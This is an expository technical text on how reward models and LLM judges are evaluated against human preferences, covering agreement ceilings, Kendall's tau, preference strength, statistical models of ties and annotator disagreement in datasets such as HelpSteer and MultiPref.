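Small panels can also make people look more united than they are. On a pair that divides the public evenly, three annotators always produce a majority of at least two to one, and on average 75% of them are in the majority. That share would be too high a ceiling, since the true figure is 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids reusing the same labels by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one for calculating the ceiling and the other for scoring the model. If a model still beats the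 ceiling, the paper treats this as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels leaked into training or that the two calculations don't match, rather than as evidence that the model is superhuman.

Having only one human vote per contest creates a different problem, because when a judge disagrees with the vote, nobody can tell whether the judge is wrong or the voter is unusual. In *Swapping the Judge*, three low-cost judges from different companies all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the contests where each judge named a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or some voters may have picked the answer most readers would think worse, in which case three good judges would also disagree with the vote together. The study can't separate these explanations with one vote per contest, but a few more votes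 on those contests would help considerably.

### From pairs to rankings

Studies usually report the match between two rankings of systems as Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho. Tau counts pairs of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Spearman's rho uses the distance d between each system's positions in the two rankings, with n systems:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

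Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho are both 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If a reward model ranks five chatbots and swaps the top two, one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order, so tau is 0.8 and rho is 0.9. If it ranks the best chatbot last and keeps the others in order, four pairs are wrong, so tau is 0.2 and rho is 0. A single large mistake lowers rho more than tau because rho squares the differences in rank.

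Because random errors average out, even a reward model that agrees with only 58% of individual votes can rank systems well if it judges enough pairs. If people prefer X to Y in 60% of pairs, the model will favour X in 0.58 × 0.60 + 0.42 × 0.40, or 51.6%. The table gives the chance that this tiny lead puts X ahead:

| Pairs judged | People prefer X 60–40 | People prefer X 70–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 74% |
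| 1,000 | 84% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In an example with five chatbots, each beats the next one 60–40, and the gaps are larger between those further apart. With 10,000 pairs for every match, the model would rank all five correctly more than 99% of the time but still be wrong on 42% of pairs.

A bias toward Y's style could put Y ahead of X in the same model's ranking. If the model switched to Y in one in ten of the cases where it would have favoured X, X's share would fall from 51.6% to 46.4%. Accuracy on these pairs would drop by less than 2 points, to 56.2%.

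*Swapping the Judge* counted how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably reproduce the direction of the human vote, using 23 pairs of systems with a clear human favourite. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the pairs, while eight pairs needed at least 50 human votes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did not reliably reproduce the direction of the human vote for 16 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than voters did, and averaging more verdicts can't remove that bias.

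A judge can need fewer verdicts than people do if it picks the popular answer on each prompt. Its verdicts then leave out the personal tastes that make single votes noisy, which widens the gap between two systems. Random errors, as in the earlier example, always shrink that gap. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested reward models and LLM judges on 63 systems. They found that some judges, which they call decisive, consistently exaggerate the difference between strong and weak systems. They also concluded that judges with better verdicts on individual answers did not always rank systems better.

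A judge model's own mistakes can bias its grading, even if it doesn't favour a particular style. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This effect was especially large for models from the judge's own provider. Each judge also underestimated models stronger than itself because it marked down correct answers to questions it got wrong. These errors bring the models' scores closer together, and the larger overestimates for models from the judge's provider can change the ranking.

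Even a judge that treats every system alike can produce a wrong ranking if it uses more than two grades. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) analyse when rankings stay correct despite a judge's mistakes, and give a theoretical reason why judges do better with two grades. If a judge passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, whichever system wrote them, then a system with more good answers always gets more passes. This can fail with three grades. Suppose a judge grades 1s and 3s correctly but gives answers that deserve a 2 an average of 2.8, whichever system wrote them. A system whose answers are half 1s and half 3s deserves an average of 2.0 and gets 2.0. A system with 90% 2s and 10% 1s deserves 1.9 but gets 2.62, so the judge wrongly ranks it higher.

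### Mixing prompt types

Pooled accuracy is an average weighted by how many pairs of each type the test contains, so comparing pooled scores from tests with different mixes can make the worse model look better. Suppose one reward model is right on 76% of coding pairs and 60% of creative-writing pairs, and a second is right on 74% and 58%. The first scores 64.8% on a test with 30% coding pairs and 70% creative-writing pairs. The second scores 69.2% on a test with those proportions reversed, even though it is less accurate on both types.

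Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison between them fair, but the pooled score still describes only that mix of pairs. With separate scores for each type, a developer can compute an average for their own product by weighting each type's score by that type's share of users' requests. Equal weights suit a developer who cares as much about rare types of request as common ones. Frick and colleagues provide scores for subsets such as mathematics and instruction following. A prompt in their data can belong to more than one category, so one can't recover the overall score by simply averaging the category scores.

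The ceiling also differs by prompt type. If two people agree on 80% of coding pairs and 60% of writing pairs, the ceiling is between 80% and 89% for coding and between 60% and 72% for writing. A reward model that scores 74% on coding and 64% on writing is at least 6 points below the ceiling on coding, but it might already be at the ceiling on writing, despite the lower score. Retraining it on more writing data could waste money. A study that reports accuracy by prompt type should therefore report human–human agreement by type too.

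In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, the rank correlation between LLM judges and human panels varied with the judge and the type of prompt, and was typically no higher than 0.35.

All of these figures need confidence intervals, and for kappa, rank correlations and ceilings the easiest method is the bootstrap. The developer draws prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then recomputes the statistic. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. *Swapping the Judge* resampled contests in this way and got an interval of 0.56 to 0.72 for its judges' median tau of 0.67. That interval accounts for random variation in which contests were sampled but not for the choice of systems, so nine other chatbots could have given a quite different tau.

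## Preference strength and ties

Pairwise accuracy gives a reward model the same credit for identifying a slightly better answer as a far better one, and it ignores pairs that annotators rated as ties. After reading both answers, an annotator can record a tie or the strength of a preference with one more click, and this information can change which reward model ranks highest.

### Grades of preference

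*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of answers on a six-step scale. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 meant the second answer was slightly better, better or much better, and −1, −2 and −3 meant the same for the first. The scale had no zero because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences rather than stay neutral. Annotators could decline to choose only by marking both answers invalid.

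For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar grades and rounded the result. They discarded 10% of pairs because even those three grades were too far apart, and 22% because the average rounded to zero. The average of −1, −1 and 1 rounds to zero, so some discarded pairs had a two-to-one majority. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878 because the researchers had removed outlying grades and the pairs that divided people, not because the annotators had become more consistent. The remaining pairs would therefore be an easier test for a reward model.

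The simplest way to use grades in a test is to report accuracy separately for each one. Here is an invented reward model on 200 pairs:

| Grade | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Better | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Much better | 40 | 36 | 90% |

The model's overall accuracy is 70.5%. If the test had 40 slight preferences and 100 strong ones, the model would score 79.5%, so two published accuracies can differ just because one test has more clear-cut pairs. Accuracy typically rises with preference strength, as it did for Meta's reward models for its Llama 2 chatbot. This is probably partly because people disagree more about slight differences, which limits how accurate a model can be on those pairs.

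A developer who worries most about big mistakes can weight each pair by its grade. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the model scores 258 of 340 points, or 75.9%. But one "much better" pair then counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs, and nobody asked the annotators whether it matters that much. Weighting also makes the result noisier, so the 200 weighted pairs give about as much precision as 165 unweighted ones.

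The developer can also check whether the reward margin grows with the grade by correlating the size of the margin with the size of the grade, ignoring signs. If both numbers keep a sign showing whether the left or right answer was preferred, the correlation can mislead. Suppose a model picked the preferred answer in all 200 pairs, each time by a margin of exactly 1. Its margins would contain no information about preference strength, but if left and right won equally often, their correlation with the signed grades would be 0.91 because the signs match.

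Calibration is the match between predicted and actual frequencies, and testing it doesn't require people to grade how strongly they prefer an answer. The developer groups pairs with similar score margins and counts how often people chose the higher-scoring answer. For margins near 1, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they will choose it 73% of the time. If they chose it in only 62% of those pairs, the model is overconfident there, and multiplying all its scores by 0.49 would correct the prediction without changing which answer scores higher in any pair.

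### Why a large margin need not mean a strong preference

Even a perfectly calibrated margin measures how many people prefer an answer, not how much they prefer it. Suppose two recipes are identical except that one has a typo. If 95% of readers pick the clean one and call it slightly better, the calibrated margin is 2.9. If 55% of readers find a sarcastic poem much better than a sentimental one and the other 45% find it much worse, the margin is 0.2, although every reader has a strong preference.

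Margins also depend on how long the model trains. After the model ranks a pair correctly, widening the margin from 3 to 6 still cuts the loss from 0.049 to 0.002. Further passes over the same data can therefore inflate margins without adding information about people's preferences.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, trained a video reward model partly on 12,000 pairs in which a real video was always preferred to a generated one. They argue that a model can widen its margin on such easy pairs by picking up superficial artefacts, and then becomes less sensitive to fine differences between two generated videos. To prevent this, they track the average margin on close pairs and stop an easy pair from influencing training when its margin exceeds that average.

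### Training on strength

A developer who wants margins to reflect strength can put the grades into the loss. Wang and colleagues compared three versions. Write d for the margin in favour of the preferred answer, m for its grade (1, 2 or 3) and σ(d) for the Bradley–Terry probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)):

Regular loss = −log σ(d)

Margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

Scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, asks for a wider gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss treats the grade as importance, as if the model saw a "much better" pair three times. For such a pair, the push on the margin is:

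| Current margin | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

At a reward margin of 1, the two graded losses have gradients of about the same size. At a margin of 4, the scaled loss's gradient is close to zero, while the margin loss's is still noticeable. The margin loss thus assumes that "much better" corresponds to about two more points of reward than "slightly better", although annotators did not grade in points of reward.

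Wang and colleagues trained all three versions from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, the regular and margin losses both scored 91.5% and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the regular loss scored 92.7%, the margin loss 93.0% and the scaled loss 93.7%. The scaled loss therefore led by 1.2 points in the first comparison and 0.7 in the second. These results suggest that grades help a model identify the preferred answer. They don't show whether its margins match how strongly people feel, because RewardBench only measures which answer scores higher.

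*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, from February 2026, changes what the model outputs. In this ordinal approach the model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale instead of a single score. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A over B) = sum over ratings s of P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s)

If answer A has probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 of being rated 1, 2 and 3, and answer B has probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, then A wins with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.57. B wins with probability 0.13, and their ratings are equal with probability 0.30. A wide distribution over ratings can represent doubt about an answer, and one with two peaks can represent disagreement between annotators.

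The basic version learns only from which answer won each comparison. To anchor the ratings, Region Flooding Tuning adds labels that mark individual answers as good, normal or bad. It moves each answer's probability into the matching part of the scale, while still pushing the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. Two good answers should then both get high ratings, which ordinary Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure.

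On the public votes that Frick and colleagues collected, the quality labels raised accuracy at all four model sizes, but only by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The best of these models reached 65.3%, below the 68.3% of a Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek. Averaged across four benchmarks, the ordinal models did better than the DeepSeek model, scoring up to 74.2% against its 68.6%. The models also differ in their starting points, so the ordinal method may not have caused either gap.

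### What a tie can mean

Annotators call ties for different reasons, and each reason has a different implication for the reward model:

| Reason for the tie | Implication for the reward model |
|---|---|
| Both answers are equally good | Both scores should be high and close together |
| Both answers are equally bad | Both scores should be low and close together |
| The annotator cannot tell | None, until someone better informed judges the pair |
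| People are split | A margin near zero fits the votes, but individual readers may care a lot which answer they get |

An annotation form can offer separate buttons for the first three. A split appears only when several people judge the same pair. In HelpSteer2-Preference, every label of zero is a split, because individual annotators could not enter zero.

Rating systems such as Elo, familiar from chess, treat a draw between two chatbots as evidence that they are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested the effect of ignoring draws when updating the ratings. They used three sets of public votes, of which roughly 30–40% were draws, replayed the votes in order and predicted each outcome, draws included, from the ratings so far. Ignoring draws in the updates improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3% in relative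 terms, depending on the rating system. With Bradley–Terry ratings on SearchArena, a set of votes on AI search tools, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

Chatbots with similar ratings drew barely more often than chatbots with different ones, and the prompt had a larger effect. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective. If a typical prompt ends in a draw 35% of the time, the easiest would do so about 48% of the time. The most subjective prompts produced fewer draws, and the researchers suggest this may be because people react more strongly to creative work.

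This is good evidence that a draw doesn't indicate that two chatbots are equally able, but it doesn't show that their answers differed in quality. If both chatbots correctly name the capital of France, a draw is an accurate verdict on the answers but provides almost no information about the chatbots. Dropping ties from a test of reward models therefore probably removes more easy factual prompts than creative ones, which changes the mix of prompts.

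### Two formulas for ties

Statisticians worked on ties long before anyone trained a reward model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the work back to 1960, when Glenn and David added a threshold to Thurstone's model. Rao and Kupper did the same for the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. They assumed that a judge perceives the difference between two items with some random error, and calls a tie if the perceived difference is too small. With d = r(A) − r(B), their formulas are

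P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

The threshold is log θ, and when θ = 1 the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If A's score is 1 higher than B's and θ = 2, A wins with probability 0.58, the two tie with probability 0.27, and A loses with probability 0.16 (these sum to 1.01 because of rounding).

Davidson's formulas of 1970 make the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. In a notation close to that of *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022), they are

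P(A wins) = e^r(A) / D

P(tie) = ν√(e^r(A) × e^r(B)) / D

D = e^r(A) + e^r(B) + ν√(e^r(A) × e^r(B))

When ν = 1, equally good answers tie a third of the time, as they do in the Rao–Kupper model when θ = 2. With ν = 1 and a gap of 1, the probability is 0.51 that A wins, 0.31 that the answers tie and 0.19 that A loses.

The two models give different results when a developer discards the ties. Under Davidson's model, A wins 73% of the remaining contests, exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) explains that Davidson's model respects Luce's axiom, the principle that adding an option (here, the tie) doesn't change the odds between the other two. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A wins 79% of the remaining contests, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would estimate the gap as 1.31 instead of 1.

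Both original models use a single parameter for all ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) adds parameters that let some chatbots tie more often than others. Given the findings of Tang and colleagues, parameters for the prompt's difficulty and subjectivity might help more.

Instead of discarding ties, a developer can force annotators to choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) showed in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that this shrinks the learned margins if the Rao–Kupper model is true and annotators pick at random whenever they see no difference. With θ = 2, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.90, and the shrinkage never exceeds log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.22 here. The order of the answers stays the same, so pairwise accuracy would not reveal the shrinkage.

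The researchers also trained language models on data with ties, and the tie model beat the Bradley–Terry model, but other language models had supplied the tie labels. Liu and colleagues say their main limitation is the lack of ties labeled by humans, which are scarce and expensive to collect. Their evidence that ties are common is also indirect, because it comes from pairs to which ten reward models gave an average margin near zero. One of those pairs contains two quite different accounts of *Oliver Twist*.

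Annotators probably don't choose at random between tied answers either. When two answers in HelpSteer2-Preference had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Many apparent ties may be small preferences, in which case forcing a choice would add information as well as noise.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) also had no human-labelled ties. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and treated the two with the closest automatic scores as a tie. Adding these pairs to the training data made translations worse with ordinary DPO, but not with versions of DPO that used the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula.

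### Counting ties in the score

Suppose people judge 100 pairs, call 30 of them ties and pick a winner in the other 70. A reward model never predicts a tie and agrees with people on 49 of the 70. Its accuracy is 70% if the developer drops the ties, 64% if each tie earns half a point and 49% if ties count as errors. Under the last rule, a model that picked all 70 winners correctly but never predicted a tie would score 70%.

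The choice of rule matters more when comparing X with a judge, Y, that can call ties. Suppose Y calls a tie on 20 of the 30 pairs that people tied. On the other 70 pairs, it picks the right winner 38 times, picks the wrong one 12 times and calls a tie 20 times.

| Scoring rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drop human ties and count Y's other ties as errors | 70% | 54% |
| Drop every pair that either side ties | 70% | 76% |
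| Count exact matches, including correct ties | 49% | 58% |
| As above, plus half a point when only one side calls a tie | 64% | 73% |

X leads comfortably under the first rule and trails under the other three.

Half credit has some theoretical support for ranking chatbots. If every chatbot is compared with every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks them in the same order as a league that gives two points for a win and one for a tie, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). For a reward model or judge, half a point is just what a coin toss would earn on average. Malik and colleagues extend this to judges that rate four answers separately. If the right answer shares the top rating with one wrong answer, the judge gets half a point, and if all four share it, a quarter.

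The same problem arose earlier in machine translation, where automatic metrics score translations much as reward models score answers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compared metrics on several versions of Kendall's tau. A metric based on GPT-4 ratings, which often gives different translations the same score, came first of 18 on one version but fifteenth on another that counts a metric's ties as errors. On that second version, breaking ties at random would have raised the score of another metric, MaTESe, from −0.46 to about 0.15. Deutsch and colleagues recommend counting exact matches, including correct ties.

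### Calling a tie by threshold

Counting exact matches puts scalar models at a disadvantage, because they almost never give two answers the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count two scores as a tie whenever they differ by less than a threshold. They choose the threshold by trying the score differences in the data and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy. Suppose a threshold produces ties for X on 18 of the 30 human ties, but also on 14 decisive pairs, 8 of which X had ranked correctly. X gains 18 matches and loses 8, so its accuracy rises from 49% to 59%.

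A developer can abuse such a threshold if the score excludes every pair that either side calls a tie. X would then rise from 70% to 73%, because the threshold removes 6 of its 21 mistakes along with 8 correct judgments. Deutsch and colleagues found a more drastic version of this trick. The translation competition they studied averaged correlations over groups of translations, one group per source sentence, and left out any group in which a metric gave every translation the same score. They rounded one metric's scores into a few wide bands, which removed difficult groups and raised its average correlation by a large margin.

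The loophole had already affected real results. MaTESe scored 0.281 on 773 sentences, while a metric called Metric-X scored 0.270 on 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296.

Counting exact matches closes the loophole but can reward a model for calling ties too often. In the English–German data, people's scores tied on 53% of pairs. A dummy metric that always calls a tie matched them 53.4% of the time on average, while the best real metric matched them only 60.5% of the time. A test should therefore report this baseline and show separately how well a model does on ties and on decisive pairs.

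When ties are less common, the best threshold can be zero. Under the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 2, two answers with equal scores each have a one-third chance of winning and a one-third chance of tying. Any gap in their scores makes a win for the higher-scoring answer more likely than a tie. Predicting ties would therefore not improve accuracy, even if all these probabilities were known exactly.

A tie threshold fitted on one dataset can fail on another. For English–German, using a threshold from a different year changed accuracy by only about 2%. For Chinese–English, where ties made up 23% of pairs in one year and 41% in the next, the thresholds did not transfer. Deutsch and colleagues still defend fitting the threshold on the test data because every metric gets the same advantage. Tang and colleagues fitted theirs on the first 5% of votes and tested on the rest, which is safer for estimating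 how a reward model will do on new pairs.

Reward scores from different prompts have no common scale, so a single threshold for ties may be too high for coding and too low for poetry. Thresholds can also produce inconsistent verdicts. If three answers score 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 and the threshold is 0.6, the second ties with both of the others, but the third beats the first.

### Questions with several right answers

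RewardBench 2 tests ties without asking people for tie labels. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one and give correct answers, such as red and green, similar scores.

The score combines two checks. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose the correct answers score 5.0, 4.6 and 4.1 and the best wrong answer scores 2.0. The gap is 2.1 and the spread is 0.9, so the model passes both checks. If the correct answers score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.2, the gap is 0.2 and the spread is 2.8, so the model passes only the first.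 In RLHF, such a model would push a chatbot towards the highest-scoring correct answer more strongly than away from wrong answers.

In the results of Malik and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the best overall average, 84.1, but scores 81.2 on Ties. The best score on Ties is 90.6, from the judge LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, which averages 80.5 overall. The average weights six subsets equally, and Skywork's 17.5-point lead on precise instructions more than offsets its deficit on Ties. The five subsets besides Ties check only whether the one correct answer ranks first, so a model can do well on them even if it has strong, arbitrary preferences among equally good answers.

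Model size may also affect scores on Ties. Malik and colleagues built two reward models from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using the same training data, and these scored 76.4 and 88.3. But a reward model built from a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters scored 87.6. The subset has just 102 prompts, so the gap of about 9 points between Skywork and LMUnit is roughly as large as its margin of error. The correct answers in this subset are also equal only in correctness, and nobody asked people whether they liked them equally.

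## Tests on paid annotators' labels, and how often annotators disagree

Much of the published evidence that reward models agree with people comes from the companies that trained them. A company trains a reward model on most of its annotators' choices and tests it on the rest. The resulting accuracy is easy to measure, but it is only as informative as the labels. Annotators disagree on many pairs of responses, which some researchers consider a flaw in the data and others do not.

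### The early developer tests

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked annotators to choose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons and trained reward models to predict the choices. The table compares their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model with the annotators. In each row, the same language model wrote both summaries in every pair, so the reward model couldn't score well just by recognising the stronger language model.

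| Summaries by | Two annotators agree | Reward model agrees with an annotator | Range for the human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, Reddit posts | 68.6% | 70.8% | 69–80% |
| Large model, Reddit posts | 70.8% | 69.7% | 71–82% |
| Large model after RLHF, Reddit posts | 60.4% | 62.3% | 60–73% |
| Large model trained on news, news articles | 66.9% | 66.5% | 67–79% |

The last column applies the ceiling formula to the second column. The reward model matched an annotator about as often as another annotator did, but a better model could probably have matched more often. On the first set, the majority view of at least three other annotators matched an individual's label 74.4% of the time, and a perfect reward model should do at least as well. Some of the human figures are imprecise. For example, the 60.4% has a standard error of 5.9 points.

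On the news articles, always picking the longer summary would have matched the annotators 62.4% of the time, only 4 percentage points less than the reward model. The reward model also seems to have given length more weight than people did. When someone improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the new version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

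In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from summaries to the much wider range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. The reward model was part of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so one ranking could produce up to 36 pairs. These annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

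The researchers also tested reward models on annotators whose labels they had not used in training. They split the annotators into five groups, then trained on four and tested on the fifth, leaving out each group once. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out.

A loss of 2.8 points is small, but this test was fairly easy because, with about eight people in each group, many personal tastes would average out. OpenAI hired a separate set of annotators without a screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, but the 69.6% figure doesn't come from them.

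Anthropic published a comparable test in 2022, and Meta did so in 2023. Anthropic's test, for an assistant trained to be helpful and harmless, also covered calibration. In Meta's test, for Llama 2, accuracy was higher when annotators preferred one response more strongly. Human agreement varies in a similar way. Stiennon and colleagues put agreement with their annotators at about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, and about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

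### What the annotators had learned

Stiennon and colleagues hired annotators to apply the researchers' own standard for a good summary, rather than simply report what they liked, because the researchers couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. New annotators went through paid training, and on some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. By the end, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of pairs, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

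Having a small team teach its standard to contractors is a sensible way to get consistent labels. A reward model that predicts those labels well has learned that team's standard, which other readers may not share. Of the 21 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and none was over 60.

The instructions can also change between training and testing. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and one answer explains how while the other refuses. The same annotator might prefer the explanation under the first instruction and the refusal under the second. A reward model trained on the first set of labels would be less accurate on the second, even though the annotators' own preferences hadn't changed.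 The annotators also had to guess what the customer wanted, because they hadn't written the prompts.

The test pairs also tend to resemble the training pairs. Ouyang and colleagues kept each customer's prompts entirely in training or in testing, which prevents some memorisation. But all the customers used the same service, and most of the answers came from a few closely related models, so high accuracy on these pairs doesn't guarantee high accuracy on answers from a newer chatbot. The news articles in the first table are a partial exception, because the reward model had learned only from Reddit summaries but still came within half a point of human–human agreement.

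### Removing contested pairs

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, but some later datasets have several. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Outside vendors recruited specialists for NVIDIA, where the researchers work: people with relevant degrees for science and engineering prompts, software engineers for code, and fluent speakers for 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair on the same six-step scale as in HelpSteer2-Preference and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the web but not use a language model.

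Weighted kappa was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and engineering, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for other languages. These values are very high, but as with HelpSteer2-Preference, they were calculated only on the labels left after filtering. The researchers dropped every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For the rest, they again kept only the three closest grades, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. They argue that such large disagreement means the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important.

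The filter can hide disagreement about which answer is better. Suppose five annotators give grades of 1, 1, 2, −2 and −3. The filter keeps the three closest grades, 1, 1 and 2, whose average of 1.33 rounds to 1. The dataset then records that the second answer is slightly better, with no dissent, although two of the five annotators clearly preferred the first.

Filtering also affects measured accuracy. Take 1,000 pairs, of which 600 are clear and 400 are contested:

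| | Clear pairs | Contested pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer the popular answer | 90% | 55% | 76% |
| How often the reward model picks the popular answer | 95% | 60% | 81% |
| Accuracy against one person's label | 86% | 51% | 72% |

If the developer removes the contested pairs, the same reward model's accuracy rises from 72% to 86%. The human ceiling also rises, from 76% to 90%, so the model stays 4 points below it. Reporting accuracy next to the ceiling therefore shows that the model is no closer to the ceiling, provided that both figures come from the same pairs. Reporting how many pairs the developer removed would also help.

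Researchers have treated contested pairs differently in training. Wang and colleagues kept pairs with an average grade near zero in the public dataset but left them out when training their reward models. Stiennon and colleagues found that the filters they tried on training data generally made reward models less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but training on them was still better than discarding them. However, Stiennon and colleagues tested only on the more confident labels when choosing between reward models.

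The strength of the preferences annotators report may depend on who manages them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the vendor Scale AI supplied labels for general, science and coding prompts, mostly near "better" in one direction or the other. Another vendor, Translated, labelled the multilingual prompts, and its annotators' grades clustered around zero (no preference). Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older source. But the coding prompts came from that source too, which is some evidence for the first explanation. If it is correct, "much better" from one vendor may mean no more than "better" from another.

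### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreements between annotators instead of filtering them out. They obtained each annotator's labels for two public datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs and said whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in ratings.

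A pair counts as diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer was significantly preferred by at least one annotator. The weighted kappas, 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, are far below those for HelpSteer3-Preference, largely because these labels were unfiltered.

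Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
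| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors and made-up facts | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One prompt in MultiPref asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer listed considerations in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Someone could reasonably prefer the first for help deciding or the second for a quick reply.

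Aesthetic taste matters mostly for creative writing. Annotators may also disagree because they notice different errors or differ on how serious an error is.

### Reward margins on divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would score two answers far apart when people agree on which is better and close together when they are divided. The researchers trained several models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. One HelpSteer2 model, which predicted ratings from 1 to 5, rated the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs and 0.86 apart on ties. The average gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on those with significant preferences on both sides. The model therefore treated strongly divided pairs more like agreed pairs than like ties.

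Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made the models less confident in general. For a Bradley–Terry model on MultiPref, the average predicted probability that the higher-scored response would be preferred fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. But the model's predictions still did not identify which pairs annotators disagreed on.

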